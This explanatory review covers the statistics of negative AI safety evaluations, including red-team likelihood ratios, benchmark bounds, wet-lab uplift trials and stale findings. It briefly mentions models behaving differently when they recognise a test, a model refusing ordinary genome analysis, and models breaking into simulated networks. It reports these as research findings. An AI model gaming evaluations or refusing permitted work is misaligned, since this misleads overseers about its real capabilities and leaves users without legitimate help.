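The likelihood ratio depends partly on this sensitivity. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth. Getting as much evidence from a benchmark would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Two such campaigns, run from scratch by different people, would divide the odds that the model is dangerous by 81, and three would divide them by 729. The percentages are illustrative,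 but they show why skilled elicitation can provide more evidence than a long list of prompts.

But a high success rate is not enough. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure has a likelihood ratio of only two-thirds, and even five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure of the better campaign. Red teams usually publish their attacks' success rate, but to interpret a failure, readers also need to know how often the same attacks succeed against acceptably safe models. Kaur accepts that this second figure is harder to estimate.

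According to Kaur, labs routinely build reference models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests detect the capability in those models. Where real cases are too rare, testers can plant some. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends this for checking whether human reviewers still catch AI errors, and cites two precedents: nuclear reactor operators requalify on simulated emergencies, and software engineers insert faults to see whether their tests find them. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026), which sets out an audit for claims that an AI agent has gained a new ability, relies on a positive control, rather than the agent's low score, to show that the audit can tell real ability from its absence.

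A control has to resemble the model under test. If that model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean result is weaker evidence than calculated.

### When 520 prompts are worth 150

Test writers often produce prompts from templates, so a set may contain ten versions of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, and the extra versions add little. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

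1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and a clean run would give an upper bound of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a model that represents the correlation directly when it is large.

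The same problem arises when testers count a long conversation as many trials. A red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one campaign. Kaur thinks counting each message as a trial is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

Published results don't always allow readers to make the correction. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 out of 328 prompts produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that produce such an answer. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. As Kaur notes, users receive answers, so the rate per answer would have been more useful.

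Sampling several answers is still worthwhile. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from a small Llama model with the majority verdict over 20 runs that used different random seeds and settings. A single answer disagreed with the majority for about 7.5% of prompts, and sampling three answers reduced this to 5%. But the majority verdict is a lenient standard for dangerous requests, because a prompt that produces harmful help in one of 20 runs counts as safe, even though an attacker could send it 20 times.

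### Claims that no number of prompts can support

An upper bound applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another well-known set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, and a test of dangerous requests ought to differ from ordinary use. No one knows whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists. Kaur thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

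*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies how far a finite test can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. To measure a model's average performance in each of many unrelated settings, the number of trials must be proportional to the number of settings. If the settings overlap enough, one well-chosen sample can serve for many of them, and the total grows much more slowly. Claims about averages are therefore feasible, though they sometimes require many trials.

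Claims that a model never fails are much harder to support. All of a model's errors could fall on a small set of tasks that the evaluator did not try. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some broad classes of task and model, evaluators cannot reliably distinguish such a model from a perfect one with any feasible number of queries. The proof assumes that evaluators see only inputs and outputs and know nothing else that links the model's behaviour on different tasks. Evidence about the model's internal workings might supply that link.

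### Testing against a stated limit

Many policies imply a limit on how often a model can succeed at a dangerous task, such as less than 1% of the time, rather than requiring that it never succeed. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats a negative finding as a one-sided test against such a limit. The evaluator assumes that the model's success rate is at or above the limit, and may call the capability absent only if the results would be very unlikely on that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the capability is absent, whereas an ordinary significance test puts it on the claim that the capability is present.

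For a limit of 1%, 299 trials with no successes are enough. But a model well below the limit may still succeed occasionally, so evaluators must also consider statistical power, the probability that a study reaches a significant result when what it is trying to show is true. Suppose the model's real success rate is 0.2%. It has only a 55% chance of completing 299 trials without a success. If the evaluator plans 473 trials and allows one success, the test is just as strict and its power rises to 76%. With 628 trials and two successes allowed, the power is 87%.

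Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were too small to establish the limits their policy claims implied, though the models may well have been within those limits. For example, zero successes in 50 attempts gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate, which is too high to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

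A test set large enough to bound one model's harm rate can be far too small to show that the model improved on its predecessor. Kaur estimates that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would have only a 23% chance of detecting that a new model had half the harm rate of an old one, if the old rate was 1%. For an 80% chance, each model would have to be tested on about 3,700 prompts.

Evaluators can save trials by checking results as they arrive, provided they fix the stopping rule first. In a sequential probability ratio test, they update a likelihood ratio after every trial and stop when it crosses either of two boundaries. For example, an evaluator might test a 1% success rate against a 0.1% rate, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. Each failure by the model multiplies the ratio by 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. The evaluator concludes that the rate is low when the ratio falls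 to 1/19, which takes 326 failures in a row. One success along the way adds about 255 trials. Two early successes push the ratio above 19, and the evaluator concludes that the rate is high. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version of the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

Developers also tend to test for many capabilities at once, and each extra bound raises the chance that at least one is wrong. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance among the tests. For ten capabilities with 520 clean prompts each, the upper bound on each rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.0%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) covers a related case, in which a tester watches for many types of failure and sees none.

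### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

In an uplift trial, some people succeed without any AI, so the rule of three doesn't apply. Researchers need an equivalence test, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends for showing that an effect is negligible. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method. Before seeing the data, researchers set a margin based on the smallest effect they would care about. They then run two one-sided tests, one in each direction, and claim equivalence only if both reject an effect as large as the margin. At the conventional 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margins. In a study of dangerous uplift, only an increase is worrying, so it is enough for the whole interval to lie below the upper margin.

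AI developers rarely do this. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, a smaller version that is cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. None had a margin set in advance, and five were published with too little detail for anyone to check the numbers. Singh doesn't call any of them false. The audit matters for safety because a developer that has tested one model may want to apply the result to a modified version, arguing that the two perform alike.

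Models with similar scores can still differ on many individual questions. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on 1,000 maths problems. Yet they differed on almost 18% of the problems, with each version right on about half of those. An evaluator would need 2,730 problems to show that their scores differ by no more than 2 points. The number of questions needed rises steeply as the margin shrinks. On a popular test of general knowledge, a typical comparison needs 962 questions for a 3-point margin, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point.

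A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can always pick one that the result satisfies. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, avoids this problem by reporting the tightest margin the data support, which readers can compare with whatever effect they think is important. The study has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect statistically significant. A conventional test would therefore have been misleading because it could make a trivial effect look important, whereas a small trial can miss an important one.

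Drug regulators have long combined a fixed margin with a positive control. Some medicines can cause a dangerous heart rhythm by lengthening the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover electrically. Under the international guideline *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (ICH, 2005), a study is negative if the upper 95% bound on the drug's largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. Some participants receive the positive control, a drug known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds.

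AI safety has no agreed equivalent of the 10 milliseconds, and the choice of threshold largely determines how big an uplift trial must be. In the earlier example with 50 people per group, 16% succeeded with the model and 10% without it. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 17 percentage points, so the trial could not rule out an increase of 10 points. Suppose the model makes no difference and 10% of people succeed with or without it. For an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point increase, the organisers would need about 112 people in each group. For the same chance of ruling out a 5-point increase, they would need about 446.

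## What did the largest wet-lab trial find, and how did forecasters update on it?

In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, half with the best language models then available and half with only the internet. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial to test one threat model, in which a person with no laboratory training tries to make a virus from a known genetic sequence and has nobody to ask for help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomized trial of how much language models help novices with complex laboratory work.

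### How the trial worked

The volunteers had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant kinds of laboratory work. About 81% were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The 127 who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, against a population average of 100, so a "novice" in this trial was usually a bright student.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a model group and 76 to an internet group. The model group could use the internet and any language model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The internet group could search the web and watch videos, but the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The models ran without the classifiers that normally catch dangerous requests, so the trial tested the models' ability more than their refusals.

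All participants first had four hours of training in using a language model. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers supplied equipment and materials and set a goal for each task, but gave no instructions. Participants could not email anyone or post questions on a forum.

The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. The organisers registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each had come from. The organisers relaxed the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they learned who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, was one of three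 funders and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### Nine people finished

In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If two more people in the model group had completed the tasks, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The results look different for individual tasks. The table combines success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, with ratios from the paper.

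| Task | Model group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

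The model group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with a P-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the model group succeeded at that task, against 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two versions of the sample and did not correct for the number of tests, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is slightly stronger because the model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

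Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that estimates the effect on each task partly from the results on the others. They estimated an uplift of 1.32 on the core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a "typical" task, including ones that nobody in the trial attempted, they predicted an uplift of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. People who quote the trial often mix these figures up, and 2.62 also happens to be the upper limit for the raw comparison of finishers, which adds to the confusion.

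The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Still, their best estimate is that the models helped somewhat.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, more people completed the step in the model group than in the control group. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.) Someone who gets ahead at the first step of a task tends to stay ahead at the later ones, so these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. A better analysis uses the furthest step each person reached. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to a model helped people progress.

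The model group sent an average of 23 prompts per person per day, but 40% of its members never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models came to think models would have helped them more.

### What the result excludes

The organisers planned the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

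These figures are the trial's sensitivity to effects of each size. A non-significant result had about a 64% chance of occurring if the true effect was a doubling and a 95% chance if there was no effect, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. Someone who thought these two possibilities were equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should have lowered the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

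The actual counts are more informative. If each person in the model group had a probability p of finishing, the chance that exactly 4 of 77 would finish is proportional to p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷³. Suppose that 6% would have finished without a model, which is close to the rate across both groups. The table compares that 6% rate with three higher rates. The last is the median prediction that a group of forecasters made before the trial's results came out.

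| True success rate with a model | Uplift | Chance of exactly 4 in 77 | Evidence against it, if the rate without a model is 6% | Evidence against it, if that rate is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 | 19% | | |
| 9% | 1.5 | 9% | 2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 12% | 2 | 2.5% | 8 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 27% | 4.5 | under 0.0001% | 250,000 to 1 | 26 to 1 |

A reader who starts with equal probability on these four rates and treats the 6% as certain should end with about 62% on no uplift, 30% on a 1.5-fold uplift, 8% on a doubling and almost none on the 27% rate. The trial is therefore overwhelming evidence against the forecast, but only weak evidence on whether there is a modest effect.

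The last column matters because nobody knew in advance how often novices would succeed without a model. The best estimate comes from the five people in the internet group who succeeded, and they may have been lucky. A doubling fits the data best if the true rates were about 3.9% without a model and 7.8% with one, and the evidence against it is then only 2.6 to 1. Even for a 4.5-fold uplift, the evidence against it compared with no uplift is only 26 to 1. The figure of 250,000 to 1 counts against the claim that 27% of novices with a model would succeed, not the claim that a model multiplies their chances by 4.5. People can be badly wrong about the 27% because they underestimated how hard the tasks are.

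The same distinction affects the equivalence test. In percentage points, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from −9.9 to 6.9, so the trial excludes an increase of 10 points. But the rate in the internet group was only 6.6%, so an increase of 6.9 points would more than double it. For estimating how many attackers might succeed, the ratio is more important than the difference in points, because doubling everyone's chance of success doubles the expected number who succeed. The organisers designed the trial to detect a benefit and hadn't set a margin below which they would call one negligible.

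The trial also had no positive control for help, such as a third group with a human tutor, so readers can't tell whether even excellent advice would have made a difference within eight weeks. The pass marks were at least achievable, since staff adjusted one of them to match their own results.

The trial also does not cover every stage of the threat model. The organisers supplied the materials, simplified some tasks, and had participants do each one separately, which probably made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, post questions online and use software designed for biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

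### How 77 forecasters changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's result before anyone outside the trial knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The samples are small, so the ranking of the three groups is uncertain, but all three expected a model to help more than it did.

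The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 took a second survey after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but only 40% did.

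The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk fell by a factor of 1.5, which is less than their answers about hypothetical results would suggest. The survey asked them to suppose that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the model group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded and the internet group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. They had expected a result close to the 25% case and got one close to the 5% case, so by these answers their estimate should have fallen by a factor of a little over two.

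The smaller change makes sense because the mid-2025 result is less relevant to 2028 than a 2026 trial would be, since the later trial would test models closer to those people will be using then. The comparison is also rough. A median can combine answers from different people, and rounding could greatly affect a comparison of figures as small as 0.3% and 0.2%.

A second check points the other way, because the outbreak estimate includes laboratory accidents, state programmes and trained attackers, none of which the trial tested. If novices with AI accounted for a tenth of the 0.3%, ruling them out completely would lower the estimate only to 0.27%. A fall to 0.2% makes sense only if the trial bears on at least a third of the total risk. It might, because forecasters also learned that novices without AI do worse than expected, but a much larger cut seems hard to justify.

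A reduction of about a third therefore seems reasonable, if slightly generous. Forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by considerably more than their estimates of outbreak risk. They were right to do so, since the trial came much closer to measuring the ability than the risk. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best updated much like the rest. Six lowered their estimate, eight kept it and one raised it.

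Respondents also agreed more about the risk in the second survey. Mathematically, shared evidence should bring forecasts closer together, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so we can't attribute all of the increase in agreement to the trial.

The forecasters' views about future trials are harder to defend. After learning the result, they predicted that 7% of a model group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the answers ran only from 6% to 7.5%. Even if the true success rate were 7%, chance alone would typically move the result of a 77-person group by about three points. Such close agreement about models that nobody had tried in a laboratory looks like anchoring on one noisy result. The trial gave the forecasters strong evidence about mid-2025 models, but much less about how quickly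 the next ones would improve.

One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks the result was very informative. It led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, and it established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disputed. That baseline would give people a point of comparison if a later trial found an uplift of 15 percentage points. The author also warns that trials may underestimate a model's real-world ability because many participants are slow to learn how to use it.

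### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics of the trial think novices were never the main danger, and a forecaster who agreed had good reason to leave the outbreak estimate unchanged. The people behind past biological attacks were often highly trained. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo who worked on its biological programme had graduate degrees, and the FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a senior American biodefence scientist.

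Trained people can also make better use of a model's help, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot wrong advice or ask a useful follow-up question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, for the same reasons. If trained people benefit first, a developer that waits for novices to succeed before adding safeguards will add them late.

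The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose a country has 300 million novices and 200,000 people with doctorates in biology, and that one person in a million in each group would kill on a huge scale if they could. That makes 300 dangerous novices and, on average, 0.2 dangerous experts. At that ratio of 1,500 to 1, the two groups are equally threatening if an expert is 1,500 times as likely to succeed, for example if an expert's chance is 30% and a novice's is 1 in 5,000.

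This argument assumes that the intention to kill is equally common in both groups and that a novice has some realistic chance of success. A model that triples novices' chances matters a great deal if they succeed even occasionally, but hardly matters if they essentially never get through every stage. About 6% of the trial's participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks, though the equipment and materials were supplied and the tasks were kept separate. Their chance of completing the whole process unaided must be lower, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

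Both sides can be right, because they are asking different questions. Someone who wants early warning should test trained people, while someone estimating the total risk needs to know about both groups. The Active Site trial tested only novices, so a null result there does not show that experts gain nothing. Within the trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much a model helped participants grow cells, but none of them had much experience.

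The evidence about experts comes mainly from written tasks. Anthropic has tested biologists with doctorates on planning tasks and reported gains, including nearly doubled scores on a virus-related task with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. In September 2026 it published a report on scientists' misuse of its models, which strengthens the case for paying attention to trained users. Cases of misuse are evidence about who is trying to misuse models, but to find out how much a model helps them, researchers would still need to compare them with similar people working without one.

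### Better answers on a computer

In the same month as the Active Site paper, another group published a strongly positive result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology questions and problems to solve on a computer, with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scale AI, whose researchers worked on the study, says the novices with models beat trained experts on several of the sets.

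*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that the multiple sounds more impressive than the underlying scores, which rose from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. (Those rounded scores give a ratio of 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.) But the criticism doesn't negate the effect, and the Active Site trial also had a low starting point.

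The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, a sign that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Refusals also offered little protection, since almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could have harmful uses.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because one required only a correct answer, while the other required participants to act on the answer, notice when something went wrong and try again, often over several days. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This conclusion also fits the earlier evidence. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI studies of written plans found no significant uplift, but they tested much weaker models, and previous hands-on studies were either very small or short.

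An evaluator would probably overestimate the danger from the computer-based study alone, and might underestimate it from the laboratory trial alone. Together the two studies suggest that by 2025 models could already give novices a good deal of useful information, but that something else was stopping most novices from completing the work. Many people thought the obstacle was "tacit knowledge", practical skill that people learn by doing a job and find hard to put into words.

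### Was the obstacle hands-on skill?

The reason for a negative finding affects how long it will stay true. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, better advice from a model may not help them much, but if they failed because the advice was wrong, the next model might fix the problem.

The results for growing cells had already raised doubts about the first explanation. Experts had expected this task to be difficult because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the internet group managed it with no teacher. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, go further. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a poor safeguard. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a measurement.

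In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports their findings on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

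In the original data, 60 people in the model group requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones, so the difference of 44 overstates how many people knew what to do but were unable to do it. Going by the last attempt in each notebook, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

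Twelve successes is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. Hands-on work was a much smaller obstacle than it had seemed, judging by the second figure. The models had often given bad advice at the planning stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of those consequential mistakes. The newer models also handled badly written prompts much better, which matters because novices write a lot of them.

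The 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole. People who worked out a correct plan may also have been more careful or capable at the bench than the other 31, who might have succeeded less often even with a correct plan. Better advice also helps only if people follow it. The internet group, which had no AI advice to mislead it, did about as badly at this task, with 18% succeeding.

For a rough estimate of how much better planning could help, suppose a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. On these generous assumptions, the uplift on this one task would be about 1.75, higher than the 0.85 that the trial measured but well below the 4.16 from the computer-based study, so some of the gap between advice and execution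 would remain.

The reanalysis doesn't change the mid-2025 result, since the models participants used did give them poor advice. But it weakens one reason for expecting the result to last. Anyone who lowered their estimate of future risk because they thought a lack of hands-on skill was holding novices back should now reverse part of that change. How much to reverse is a matter of judgement until someone repeats the trial with current models. Better advice at the planning stage would remove one cause of failure, but more than half of the participants who had a workable plan still failed.

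## How quickly do negative findings about AI go out of date?

When Active Site's results appeared in 2026, the models its novices had used in the summer of 2025 were no longer the best available. The results could be correct for those models and still mislead a reader about current ones.

A correct negative finding can go out of date in three ways. The most familiar is that a developer releases a better model. The finding remains true of the old model but no longer describes the one people use.

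Better elicitation can overturn a negative finding without any change to the model. This happened to the first test of GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability when a second team gave the model better scaffolding. In one sense the model had the ability all along, and only the claim that nobody could elicit it went out of date.

A negative finding can also go out of date when a model gets new tools. A model connected to a search engine, specialist software or other models may be able to do something it could not do alone.

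A company that keeps a model on its own servers can retest it when a new technique appears and withdraw it if necessary. Once a company has published a model's weights, people can keep improving elicitation and tools for as long as anyone has a copy. A negative finding about an open-weight model therefore needs a larger safety margin than the same finding about a model the developer can withdraw.

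Positive findings about AI stay accurate longer than negative ones. The successors of a 2024 model can usually do whatever it could, but its failures are a poor guide to what they can't do. So even if researchers publish positive and negative results in equal numbers and at equal speed, readers of the older literature will tend to underestimate current systems.

### How far published tests trail the best models

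Academic papers often test models that are already less capable than the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They compared the most capable model in each paper with the most capable one publicly available at the time of the test. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

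The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read stated when the test took place. For the rest, they assumed it took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The overall median fell to 3.83 if they assumed a delay of a year and rose to 14.84 if they assumed no delay. The last figure is roughly the gap a reader faces on the day a paper comes out, since it compares the tested model with the best one available that day.

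Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of these papers' abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and that the odds of this rise by 23% a year. Of the papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% reported anywhere in the full text whether it was on. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether better elicitation has already made the result out of date.

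To show how such shortcuts add up, the audit traces the score on one coding benchmark through nine downgrades, including an older model, less reasoning and fewer tools. The score falls from 80.8% to 9.9%. This is only an illustration, because just three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and several change the model along with the setting. But even small losses compound, and nine steps that each preserve 90% of performance leave only 39% of it.

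None of this proves that a newer model would have reversed any particular result. Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference (−0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20), so there is no sign that researchers get negative results by choosing weak models. But the same lag matters more for negative papers, because their conclusions are less likely to hold for later models.

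The audit covers academic papers. AI companies test new models before release, so their safety evaluations are up to date at first. They are out of date when someone later cites a system card from two models ago.

### Biology: from mild uplift to strict safeguards

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study of whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. RAND had about a dozen three-person teams write attack plans over seven weeks, some using a language model and the internet and others using only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were.

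OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without, and the students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". But a study that compares 25 people with 25 others has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large.

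The tests that developers relied on were also going out of date. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies had justified releasing models by arguing that they were too weak to be dangerous. Lab-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on one of its tasks, correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted around the start of 2025 that arguments based on a model's inability to do dangerous things would fail within a year.

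That was a good forecast, at least for biology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution. In July OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, also as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both decisions came about a year and a half after the two reassuring studies.

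By 2026 the precautions were much more visible. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused nearly all the tasks in its biosecurity benchmark, and even some ordinary analysis of the human genome. These refusals reflect Anthropic's caution and make it harder for outsiders to test what the public version can do.

The 2024 studies were not wrong about what they measured, although they were too small to support the claim that the models gave no help. They are now out of date as a guide to written planning. Zhang and colleagues later found that novices with newer models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The 2024 studies did not test hands-on work, and the Active Site trial found no significant overall benefit there even with mid-2025 models. SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of that trial gives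 some reason to expect newer models to do better. The companies adopted their stricter ratings under uncertainty, so those ratings do not prove that anyone was wrong in 2024.

### Hacking: one model generation

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, which represented a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built a series of harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no weaknesses planted by its designers.

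OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an infrastructure fault stopping its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains.

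The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. If a lab had planned to tighten its safeguards when a model succeeded in, say, 20% of attempts, this test would have given it no warning, because neither newer model had a success rate near that level.

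The finding about GPT-5.6 Sol was correct, and later results make it more informative. Nobody had planted a way in, so the test might have been impossible for any model. The Astra models served as a positive control. They passed, which showed that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were due to the model rather than the test. But as evidence of what AI can do, those failures were out of date within one model generation.

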